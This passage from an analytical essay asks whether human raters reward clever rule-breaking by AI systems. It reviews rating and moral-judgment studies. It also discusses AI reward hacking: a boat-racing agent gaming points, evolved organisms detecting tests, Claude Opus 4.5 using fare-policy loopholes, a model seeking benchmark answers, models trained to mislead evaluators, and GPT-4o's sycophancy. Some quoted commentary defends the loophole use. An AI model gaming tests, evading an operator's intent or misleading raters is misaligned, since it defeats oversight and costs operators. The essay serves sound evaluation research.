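Leniency also depends on what the ratings are for. A manager whose scores decide pay or promotion may inflate them to avoid an awkward conversation, to get someone a raise or to encourage a poor performer. Managers have less reason to do this when researchers collect the scores in confidence.

*Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1997) combined 22 studies, with a total sample of 57,775, that compared ratings for administrative purposes, such as pay and promotion, with ratings for research or staff development. The administrative ratings were 0.25 standard deviations higher on average, with a margin of error from 0.12 to 0.38. Correcting for random error in the ratings, which makes a real difference look smaller in standard deviations, raised the estimate to 0.32. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would lift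 an average employee's score above about 63% of the scores that managers give for research or staff development.

Jawahar and Williams gave every study equal weight because three of them supplied 92% of the sample and would otherwise have dominated the average. The effect varied widely between studies, and chance explained only 2% of the differences. They estimated that the true effect could range from −0.46 to 1.11 depending on the circumstances, so some raters may even be harsher when pay is at stake. The table shows how the corrected effect varied.

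| | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Real workplaces: 0.41 | Laboratories: 0.09 |
| Raters | Staff of real organizations: 0.50 | Students: 0.22 |
| Direction | Rating subordinates: 0.40 | Rating superiors: 0.09 |
| Basis for the rating | Watching the person: 0.41 | Written description: 0.15 |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, and some of these averages come from very few studies (four for written descriptions). But the overall pattern makes sense, with raters inflating scores most when they know the person and have to live with the consequences.

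A contractor who rates AI outputs is less like a manager than like a student reading a written description, because no colleague will lose a raise or complain about a low rating. We should therefore expect little of this inflation in contractors' ratings. An employee who rates their own team's model before a launch might be more like the manager.

The purpose effect may vary with performance, since someone already near the top of the scale has less to gain from inflated scores than a poor performer does, but it doesn't reward ingenuity. Jawahar and Williams warn that administrative ratings are likely to cover a narrower range. This matters when people score outputs one at a time, though an equal boost to every output would cancel out in paired comparisons. They also mention earlier research in which managers gave rebellious subordinates lower scores than their otherwise good work justified,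 which is the opposite of forgiving a talented rule-breaker.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People tend to think better of a decision when it turns out well, even if the result was luck. This is called outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988, but their first experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated that experiment with 692 participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023).

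Participants read about a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because a heart condition gave him chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. Either the patient or his physician decided to go ahead, depending on the version. Participants then learned whether the operation had succeeded or failed, and rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

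The risks were the same in every version, and nobody could have known the result in advance. Participants still rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when the operation succeeded. Even those who said the outcome shouldn't count rated it 0.64 standard deviations higher, although the margin of error for this group was wide (0.21 to 1.08).

Baron and Hershey had shown the same people both outcomes and found smaller effects, from 0.21 to 0.53. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because an effect size means something different when the same person gives both ratings. But some of their participants said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Leniency towards the ingenious malware also shrank when people judged both versions, so seeing two cases together may make people more consistent in general.

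By the same rough conversion used for the malware stories, an outcome bias of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations corresponds to a lead of about 0.9 to 1.3 points under the Bradley-Terry rule. The cleverness bonus in the separate ratings of the malware was smaller, at about 0.5. If ingenious tricks succeed more often than crude ones, raters who only like success could therefore appear to admire ingenuity.

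The heart operation broke no rule, though, so this experiment doesn't show that people forgive a breach because it worked. Research on moral judgment comes closer to showing this. Nobes (2023) describes versions of a story that differed only in who a man called Drake turned out to be. Participants thought another character, Garmess, deserved more blame and punishment when Drake was an innocent family friend.

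Nobes cites 11 other papers as evidence that outcomes strongly affect moral judgments. One of them, a 2010 paper by Gino, Lisa Shu and Max Bazerman, reported that chance outcomes influenced people's judgments of how ethical a decision was, especially when they could identify the victim. Li, Moore and colleagues, including Bazerman, repeated one of its experiments in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (2025), but their main preregistered analysis did not reproduce the result. This is a good reason to set that experiment aside, but not the other research on outcomes and blame.

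It is also unclear which outcome raters would have in mind. In the tax example, outcome bias would help the agent that rigged the comparison if raters thought about the test results and hurt it if they thought about the customers.

### Customers who share in the breach

Raters sometimes benefit from a breach themselves, as when a waiter leaves a friend's dessert off the bill. Marketing researchers call it service sweethearting when frontline staff give customers free or discounted goods and services without the firm's permission.

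Brady, Voorhees and Brusco (2012), in *Service Sweethearting*, surveyed 171 service employees and 610 of their customers, and matched each employee's behavior to the ratings from that employee's customers. Sweethearting inflated the firm's scores for satisfaction, loyalty and positive word of mouth by as much as 9%. Customers' satisfaction with the employee fully accounted for this increase.

Brady and colleagues describe the customers as conspirators, so these raters knew about the violation. Their higher ratings also look more like an outright preference than anything in the malware experiments, because the comparison is with ordinary service that followed the rules. But leaving a dessert off a bill takes no ingenuity, and the customers had an obvious reason to be pleased, since they got free food.

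The survey also can't show that the favors caused the higher ratings. Employees probably do favors for customers they already get on with, and those customers might have rated the firm highly anyway.

Ratings of AI agents that deal with the public could show the same pattern. Suppose a shop's agent approves a refund that the shop's policy forbids. The customer gives the agent a thumbs-up for the refund, not for how it broke the policy, and the shop bears the cost. If the developer trains on such ratings, the agent may learn to be generous with the shop's money.

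### Garages that pass polluting cars

Vehicle inspections show how businesses respond when customers want them to bend the rules. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test, at the time about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't attract customers with a cheaper test, but they can attract them by passing cars that should fail. In return, they get the customer's repair business in later years, which is worth far more than the fee.

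The tests read a car's onboard computer, which stores a code when it detects a fault. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the codes shortly before the test, or by connecting the equipment to a clean car of the same make and model. These tricks resemble the rigged comparison, because the test records a pass while the fault remains.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million vehicle tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They couldn't observe cheating directly, so they looked at whether stations with more competitors within 0.2 miles passed more cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for the car's mileage, age, make and model, the neighborhood, and the year of the test.

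Only 7% of cars failed. On average, each nearby competitor led a station to pass about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed, and the first competitor seemed to have about three times that effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no station had had a competitor nearby.

Their other comparisons point to cheating to win customers as the explanation:

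- Some stations, such as those run by police departments and utilities, test only their own fleets and have no customers to lose. Having more stations nearby did not raise their pass rates.
- The rules made it easier to cheat by erasing codes on cars from model years before 2001. Competition raised pass rates for those cars but had almost no effect on newer ones.
- Competition had about four times as much effect on stations in their first year of business as on established ones. New stations have few regular customers and can't offer an introductory price.
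- Competition did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations.

Bennett and colleagues still caution that they can't prove competition caused the higher pass rates, because garages choose where to open.

Customers rewarded stations for passing their cars. Owners in New York were 11% less likely to return the following year if their car had failed. An earlier study of California, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001), found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed them than to one that had failed them.

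But a driver who returns to a garage may not know that anyone cheated. Many cars pass honestly, and the owner of one that passed dishonestly may believe it is clean. These drivers resemble raters in the tax example who see only that the tests pass. Their repeat business can encourage cheating even if they would disapprove of it, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage the drivers choose.

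### How to distinguish these causes from admiration

None of these studies varied how clever the breach was, so they can't show whether raters reward cleverness. They do suggest three other explanations for a high rating: the rater may be generous in general, may forgive a breach because it worked, or may reward a breach that benefits them.

General leniency is the easiest explanation to rule out, because a lenient rater also gives honest work higher scores. It could still be mistaken for admiration if the clever violations happened to go to more lenient raters, but researchers can make that unlikely by assigning many raters at random.

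Raters who seem to admire a clever trick may instead be forgiving it because it worked or rewarding it because they benefited. These motives are harder to tell from admiration because a clever trick may work better and so benefit the rater more. In the quiz experiment, for example, the card signal may have earned students more money than the smile did.

A study based on the tax example could vary these causes separately. Raters would score rigged comparisons and deleted tests, some of which made the whole test suite pass and some of which left a test failing. A random half of the raters would receive a bonus whenever the suite passed, and the others would gain nothing. Everyone would know exactly what the agent had done, and the instructions would explicitly forbid both tricks, so that no one could excuse the rigging on the grounds that it left the tests unmodified. Each cause, acting alone,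 would then produce a different pattern:

| Cause | Rigging or deletion, when both work | A trick that works or the same trick failing | Raters with a bonus or without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| General generosity | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Forgiveness because it worked | No difference | The working trick scores higher | No difference |
| Benefit to the rater | No difference | The working trick scores higher, but only among raters with a bonus | Raters with a bonus score working tricks higher |
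| Admiration for cleverness | Rigging scores higher | No difference | No difference |

Real raters could combine several of these. If they admire a trick only when it works, for example, rigging would score higher than deletion among successful tricks but not among failed ones. Outcome bias may also influence which tricks people consider clever, because a failed trick can look foolish in hindsight. Other people should therefore judge how clever each trick is before they learn whether it succeeded.

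The study would also need to include honest reports of failure, so that it could distinguish leniency from outright preference. The clearest sign of an outright preference for cleverness would be if raters who received no bonus scored the successful rigging above the honest report but the successful deletion below it.

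## Admiration for tricksters in stories and in reports about AI

Storytellers have been inventing clever rule-breakers for thousands of years, and audiences enjoy them. AI researchers also like to share true stories about systems that gamed their tasks. These stories show that ingenious rule-breaking can please people. But someone can enjoy a story about a thief without approving of theft, and a story rarely includes an honest alternative for comparison, as a rating task can.

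### Tricksters in folklore

In folklore, a trickster is a character who gets what he wants by cunning and ignores rules that bind everyone else. The anthropologist Paul Radin made the figure well known with *The Trickster* (1956), a study of stories that the Winnebago people of North America tell about Wakdjunkaga. In one, Wakdjunkaga persuades some ducks to dance with their eyes shut so that he can wring their necks. He then falls asleep while the meat roasts, and foxes steal it. Radin stressed that this trickster dupes others and is always duped himself, so audiences can enjoy his tricks and also laugh at him.

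Lewis Hyde is more admiring in *Trickster Makes This World* (1998). He argues that tricksters cross boundaries and so show a community that its rules could be different. One of his main examples is the Greek god Hermes, who steals Apollo's cattle while still a baby and makes them walk backwards so their tracks point the wrong way. When Apollo takes him before Zeus, Hermes swears he did not drive the cattle to his house, which is literally true because he hid them somewhere else. Zeus laughs, then orders him to show Apollo where they are.

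Zeus is amused by Hermes but still rules against him, and a rater could likewise enjoy a clever violation and still mark it down. Other trickster stories invite the audience to side with the trickster. In the Brer Rabbit tales that enslaved African Americans told, a weak animal outwits stronger ones, and listeners had good reason to want him to win. However, Radin and Hyde interpreted stories and did not test how audiences judge tricksters.

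### How viewers excuse antiheroes

Media psychologists have tested this with antiheroes, protagonists who do things that most people consider wrong. According to an older theory, viewers like characters who behave well, and they enjoy seeing those characters succeed. This makes Tony Soprano's popularity hard to explain. Arthur Raney, a communication researcher, suggested that viewers excuse an antihero's behavior so that they can keep liking him. They may even assume that he is good because he is the protagonist, and interpret what he does accordingly. Psychologists use the term "moral disengagement" for this kind of excusing, which includes playing down the harm, blaming the victim and comparing the act with something worse. For example, a rater might think that rigging a comparison is at least better than deleting the tests.

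Krakowiak and Tsay, in *The Role of Moral Disengagement*, had 312 students read a short story about Craig, who is trying to climb Everest. Craig helps a stranded climber but has also embezzled money. The students then rated how much they agreed with excuses such as the claim that embezzling from a company doesn't really hurt anyone. Students who agreed more with the excuses liked Craig more (standardized coefficient of 0.40), and those who liked him more enjoyed the story more.

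This doesn't show whether students liked Craig because they had excused him or excused him because they liked him. They also didn't excuse him much, with an average agreement of 2.34 on a seven-point scale.

The researchers told a random half of the students that the story was true and the other half that it was fiction. They expected the students to excuse a fictional embezzler more readily, because he hurts no real people, but the label made no significant difference. This is some evidence that people may judge real wrongdoers as they judge fictional ones. However, both groups were reading for entertainment, and Krakowiak and Tsay suggest that people might judge a wrongdoer in a news report differently.

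### Viewers can enjoy an act they consider wrong

In the television series *24*, the agent Jack Bauer breaks rules to stop terrorists. Janicke and Raney (2015), in *Exploring the Role of Identification and Moral Disengagement*, showed a 42-minute summary of the first season to 40 fans and 61 other people. Fans enjoyed it more (8.0 against 5.9 on an 11-point scale). Among fans with otherwise similar views of Bauer, those who considered his actions less moral enjoyed the summary more (a standardized coefficient of −0.39).

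Janicke and Raney interpret this as moral disengagement. But Krakowiak and Tsay used that term for students who thought Craig's actions were justified. These fans apparently knew that Bauer was behaving badly and enjoyed the show anyway, which fits better with the idea that people can enjoy something without approving of it.

The result is also fragile, because the analysis used seven ratings to predict the enjoyment of only 40 fans. It doesn't show that fans differ from other viewers in this respect. The relationship was not statistically significant among other viewers, but its unstandardized slope was slightly steeper for them than for fans (−0.75 against −0.67).

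*When Good Characters Do Bad Things* (Krakowiak and Oliver, 2012) is more useful for distinguishing leniency from outright preference, because its experiment with 313 people compared good, bad and morally ambiguous characters. Participants liked ambiguous characters less than good ones but enjoyed their stories just as much. They liked bad characters least, but found them as suspenseful and absorbing as the others. If people who rate AI outputs respond similarly, a clever violation might win when they are asked which answer is more interesting but lose when they are asked which is better.

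One result comes closer to showing an outright preference for antiheroes, at least as characters in a drama. Janicke and Raney describe a 2009 study by Raney and colleagues in which people liked a protagonist more, and enjoyed the clip more, when the clip presented him as an antihero instead of a hero.

Other research has looked at what makes viewers forgiving:

- *Moral judgment.* The three studies in *Exploring How We Enjoy Antihero Narratives* (2012) suggest that moral judgment matters less to the enjoyment of antiheroes than the older theory predicted. People also responded differently to an antihero story if they had already seen a similar one.
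- *Tolerance of violence.* In *Modeling the antihero narrative enjoyment process*, 234 people each watched one of three feature films. Those more willing to accept violence excused the protagonist more, and this went with liking him and identifying with him.
- *Motive and mood.* Boston University's *Allure of the Antihero* describes experiments by Krakowiak and Mina Tsay-Vogel. An altruistic motive made a character's bad behavior more acceptable. People who had just written about things they were ashamed of enjoyed a story about an ambiguous character more than people who had written about things they were proud of.
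- *Direct address.* Oliver, Bilandzic and colleagues, in *A penchant for the immoral*, compared versions of a story in which the antihero did or didn't speak directly to the audience. Direct address made people feel more as if they were interacting with him, which the researchers consider important for liking an antihero.

Chatbots speak directly to their users and often sound well-meaning, so the last two findings may apply to them. A user who has come to like an assistant over a long conversation might excuse a broken rule that they would penalize in a stranger's work, though none of these studies tested this.

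The studies also didn't vary how clever the wrongdoing was. Jack Bauer mostly relies on force, and Craig's embezzlement takes no obvious ingenuity. The research helps explain why people forgive characters they like, but it doesn't show that cleverness makes people like them.

### When rule-breakers gain or lose standing

Breaking rules can also make someone look powerful. In *Breaking the Rules to Rise to Power* (2011), Gerben van Kleef and colleagues had some people read about an office visitor who took coffee without asking, or a bookkeeper who bent the accounting rules. Others watched a video of a man in a café who put his feet on a chair, dropped ash on the ground and ordered rudely. In each case, participants thought the rule-breaker had more power than someone who behaved properly in the same situation. The researchers argued that people who ignore rules look powerful because they seem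 free to do as they like.

This study compared rule-breakers with people who kept the rules, but the result doesn't necessarily show that people preferred the rule-breakers. People can consider someone powerful without thinking well of them, as they might with a bully. Putting your feet on a chair also takes no ingenuity, so it isn't an example of clever rule-bending.

Later research found that people who break norms don't always gain from it. In *Prosocial norm violations fuel power affordance* (2012), Van Kleef and colleagues found that people were more willing to give power to someone who broke a norm to benefit others, for example by taking coffee without permission and sharing it, than to someone who did so only for themselves. In a 2019 study of 19 countries, Eftychia Stamkou, Van Kleef and colleagues found that violators fared worse in cultures that put more weight on group harmony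 or strict norms. AI developers that hire raters in several countries may therefore get different judgments of the same violation.

### Frank Abagnale's invented crimes

Frank Abagnale, Gino's opening example of creative crime, is probably the best-known modern trickster. In his memoir *Catch Me If You Can* (1980), he claimed to have posed as an airline pilot, a doctor and a lawyer and to have passed $2.5 million in bad checks, all before he turned 21. Steven Spielberg turned the memoir into a successful film in 2002, and Abagnale had a long career as a speaker on fraud.

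Much of Abagnale's story appears to be false. Alan Logan's *The Greatest Hoax on Earth* (2020) uses public records to show that Abagnale was in a New York prison for most of the time between ages 17 and 20, when he was supposedly flying around the world. Reporters in the 1970s had already failed to confirm many of his claims. Abagnale has said that his co-author exaggerated parts of the book.

The crimes that Logan could document were smaller and much less ingenious. For example, Abagnale befriended the family of a flight attendant in Louisiana and stole checks from them after they welcomed him into their home. He became famous for the clever crimes in the memoir instead.

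This suggests that audiences prefer clever crimes to plain ones, but the two versions also differ in who gets hurt. The victims in the memoir are mostly banks and a large airline, which are easier to laugh at than a family. The story also had a handsome young hero and a Hollywood cast. We therefore can't infer from his popularity how much of the appeal was ingenuity, or whether people who loved the film would trust him to work for them.

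### AI systems that gamed their tasks

In the best-known AI example, a system learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gave points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the system found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored 20% more than human players on average.

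OpenAI called this behavior "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but also saw it as a sign that developers often can't specify exactly what they want. The AI Incident Database lists the same case as a failure of AI system safety.

The researchers were amused by the behavior but did not expect people to reward it. They suggested human feedback as a remedy and thought a very small amount might have stopped the boat from going in circles. A person watching the burning boat could easily have seen that it wasn't racing, but the rigged comparison in the tax example is much harder to spot.

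*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and colleagues, collects similar stories about programs that improve through mutation and selection. In one, an algorithm meant to repair a faulty sorting program made it always return an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to remove digital organisms whose mutations helped them reproduce faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop reproducing there, which let them survive.

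The word "creativity" in the title is praise, but the collection can't show how often people admire such tricks, because the authors chose anecdotes that had surprised researchers. Someone whose program failed in a dull way had no reason to contribute. The stories also describe how researchers felt after discovering a trick, and nobody asked them to score it against an honest solution.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, considered more carefully whether such tricks deserve admiration. Their DeepMind essay discusses a collection of about 60 cases. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead.

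Krakovna and colleagues consider the flipped block a good sign for someone testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm found a new way to reach the goal it was given. The same ingenuity is a problem for someone who wants stacked blocks. They compare the flipped block with Move 37, which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol. Both solutions were unexpected, but Move 37 helped AlphaGo win, which is what its developers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues add that such solutions lie on a spectrum and that there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad.

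A rater who admires a trick as evidence of a model's ability may be right about the ability. But training on high ratings makes the trick more likely to recur, so rating it highly for that reason would be a mistake. Developers who want to record ability would need to ask raters about it separately.

### How Claude Opus 4.5 got round a fare rule

These early systems could not infer what their designers wanted. A modern language model can read a rule, infer its purpose and explain how it plans to get round the rule. Anthropic described such a case when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

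The test was τ²-bench, from the company Sierra. An AI model acts as a customer service agent and has to follow a company's written policy while another model plays the customer. The airline in the test does not allow changes to basic economy bookings, its cheapest tickets. When a distressed customer asks to change one, the agent is meant to refuse.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quotes the model's reasoning. It begins with the restriction that the model couldn't change a basic economy flight. It then adds that customers with any kind of ticket could change cabin, and that customers in the higher cabins could change their flights. The model therefore planned to upgrade the customer first and change the flight afterwards. The reasoning describes this plan as more expensive for the customer but "a legitimate path within the policy".

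The benchmark scored the solution as a failure, but Anthropic called it "insightful (and legitimate)" and said that testers and customers had praised the same kind of creative problem-solving. Anthropic also acknowledged that in other contexts, finding clever ways around intended limits could count as reward hacking.

The longer technical report that accompanied the release is more critical. In it, Anthropic says the model exploited loopholes even when this conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy. One loophole was the upgrade, sometimes with the option of downgrading again after changing the flight. The other was to cancel the booking and make a new one with the dates the customer wanted, on the grounds that this was not a "modification".

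Anthropic thought the model was acting out of empathy. When one customer needed to travel at a different time after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning. In its report, Anthropic praised the model's helpfulness but also saw a gap between following the letter and the spirit of instructions. When Anthropic rewrote the policy to make clear that it was meant to rule out every way of changing a flight, the model stopped using the loopholes.

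In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a later guide for developers, Anthropic put "failed" in quotation marks and said that the model had found a better solution for the user. The Decoder retold the story when it covered the release in *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*.

### Good service or reward hacking?

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.5* that the behavior is good service. He considers it aligned unless the agent is explicitly told to follow the spirit of the rules. He says that human agents have done the same for him, and that an airline that dislikes it should fix its rule. He distinguishes it from reward hacking and calls it "munchkining", a gaming term for getting the most out of a game's rules.

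It can be called a loophole because the airline clearly wanted to stop people from changing these tickets, and the model took that into account when it looked for another way. To a customer who ends up on a new flight, "cancel and rebook" is also hard to distinguish from "change". An employee who did this regularly could cost the airline a lot of money without breaking the wording of any rule.

Whether the model defeated the rule's purpose may depend on how it got around the rule. Airlines sell cheap, inflexible tickets partly so that people who want flexibility will pay extra for it. A customer who upgrades and keeps the better seat has paid, so the airline may have little to complain about. But one who downgrades again after changing the flight may get the flexibility almost for free. The announcement describes only the simple upgrade, which is the easiest version to defend.

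The benchmark's verdict doesn't settle the matter. According to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks in an earlier version of the test had known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Anthropic made its own corrections to the newer version, which raised the scores of all three models it tested:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks | Increase (points) |
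|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

These increases don't show how often Opus 4.5 used loopholes, because Anthropic fixed other faults at the same time. Anthropic advised against using the original airline tasks to compare models. Sierra later updated the benchmark with several of Anthropic's fixes and others from outside contributors, as Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* explains.

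AI judges also disagreed about the case. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 4.5 found the decision difficult but leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline, in increasing order of confidence. The exercise was informal, and Opus was judging its own behavior, but the results suggest that whether such a trick earns a reward could depend on which AI judges it.

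Anthropic's praise comes closer to an outright preference than anything in the earlier AI stories, because Anthropic ranked the workaround above the benchmark's expected refusal. But Anthropic called the workaround legitimate, so it didn't knowingly prefer a violation to honest work. It may also have liked the customer getting a new flight more than the ingenuity. As with the deleted tests in the tax example, asking the same judges about a plain violation, such as ignoring the rule and changing the flight, would help to separate approval of the result from admiration for the ingenuity.

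The case also doesn't show that human ratings taught the model to do this. Anthropic says the behavior appeared without explicit instruction and persisted across several versions of the model during training, but doesn't trace it to any part of the training. And a company's praise in an announcement is different from a rating in its preference data.

According to PKM Wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, Anthropic was less pleased in 2026 when Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a difficult web-search question probably came from a benchmark and looked for the benchmark's own materials. The company treated this as part of a continuing struggle to keep tests valid. The trick was also ingenious, but it spoiled a measurement that Anthropic needed, whereas the fare workaround harmed only an imaginary airline.

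## What human ratings of AI outputs have been found to reward

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether people who rate AI outputs score a clever violation above a plain one or above honest work. Researchers have instead measured how often raters approve wrong answers, and how much they favor answers that are agreeable, long, confident or neatly formatted. In much of this work the raters missed the fault, so we can't tell whether they would have forgiven it if they had noticed.

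### Human labels record cheating, not approval

Several reward hacking datasets from 2026 include human labels, but these mostly record whether a model cheated rather than how people rated its work. For *hacktrace* (2026), an annotator read 305 records of AI agents writing code and marked any shortcuts the agents took. Without seeing an AI judge's decisions on the same records, the annotator chose the same category as the judge 78.5% of the time. Many of their disagreements were between similar categories, such as tampering with tests and bypassing the evaluation. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also uses human labels to check an AI monitor's verdicts.

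In the tax example, deleting the tests is tampering, and rigging the comparison is closer to a bypass. If a careful reader and the AI judge sometimes categorize such tricks differently, researchers who want to compare clever and plain violations should check that their raters can tell the two apart.

Some of the material for a direct test already exists. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three paid annotators rated synthetic records of reward hacking for realism, including whether each hack was suitably subtle, and for how much time and knowledge it took to spot the hack. Researchers could pick subtle and crude hacks from such a dataset and ask new raters to score the quality of the work.

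*BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, and two AI judges agreed that 681 runs were reward hacking. In 291 of those runs (43%), the agent identified the shortcut in its write-up but presented it as a successful strategy. Anyone who read such a write-up would know about the shortcut, so a high rating could mean they forgave or even admired it. But another AI model classified the write-ups, and no people were asked to rate them.

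Raters would also need to know what the task allowed. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) points out that an agent may consult an existing proof when it answers an ordinary request, but doing so in a job interview can be cheating. A rater who sees only the finished proof can't tell whether the agent cheated.

Two other studies showed people AI systems' work, but neither tested cleverness. Iannone and Camporese (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, had reviewers choose between two AI-written fixes for a security flaw. After each choice, the researchers falsely claimed that a human had written one of the fixes and let the reviewer reconsider. Some reviewers switched to the supposedly human fix, but most ignored the claim.

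In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what it should have done. When asked to permit these overreaching actions, two groups approved 40% and 46% of the requests. A third group, who had first written four rules for the agent, approved 67%. Their rules had already settled some of the actions and they decided only the rest, so the higher rate doesn't show that writing rules made them careless.

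These participants saw each request before they approved it, but they may not have recognized it as a violation, or may have thought the action useful anyway. Raters can therefore approve a violation they have seen, even if it isn't clever.

### Wrong answers that raters approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. People judged answers that small language models gave before and after this training.

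In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

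The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The other had learned from people's judgments of whether answers to reading questions were right. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed each problem's two simplest official tests. They chose this because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

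| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Reading, judgments of correctness | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models hardly improved at either task after training, but evaluators approved more of their answers. On the reading questions, evaluators caught fewer than half of the wrong answers the models gave after training.

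The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the few tests that evaluators tried. In one case, its program passed only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's program failed the first one.

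The evaluators almost certainly missed these faults rather than noticing and excusing them. Their only task was to judge correctness, and they earned more for judging accurately, up to $9 per program. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

The results are therefore evidence about d, the chance that a rater notices a violation, and not about the cleverness bonus. If evaluators had found the fault in every wrong program they rejected, training would have lowered d from about 0.70 to 0.52. Both figures are probably too high, because some rejections were guesses and the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection. But the fall suggests d may change during training, whereas it stayed fixed in the tax example.

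### Would ordinary training produce the same result?

The main dispute is about how realistic the training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were given only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Without the passage, they could not check whether an argument was true, though they could still reward it for being persuasive.

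The model in training didn't see much of the passage either. The code cut the text so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model can't learn to answer correctly without that information, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used general preferences with a newer model, gave both it and the reward model the full text, and let the model reason before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original setup had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its reward no longer rose while its accuracy fell. The missing text may therefore not fully explain the original result.

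Chandna and colleagues found similar but milder problems in the programming task. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read. They did not repeat that training or the reading experiment with the other reward model.

Wen and colleagues defended their choices in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that many developers have to shorten texts because they lack computing power, and said they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate a rater with no time to check a long document. Such raters are reasonable to study, but the original paper didn't mention either choice and described its setup as standard practice.

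Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so its figures still show how often these evaluators approved these wrong answers. It is now unclear whether ordinary training would produce so many such answers. The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. The programming result also provides little evidence about human ratings as a cause, because the reward came from automatic tests.

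### Noticing a fault without seeing the trick

Even a rater who spots a false answer may not know why the AI gave it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers instructed some AI assistants to make false claims to the people they advised. Participants who received feedback rated the helpful assistants as more reliable and were better at deciding when to rely on the advice. But they were unsure whether a false claim came from a malicious instruction or an honest mistake.

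A rater who noticed the rigged comparison in the tax example but took it for a bug would mark the output down without giving credit for cleverness. The chance that a rater notices a fault is therefore only an upper limit on how often admiration can affect a rating.

### Agreeable answers and the GPT-4o update

People also reward sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

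OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the users' reactions and its other tests. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

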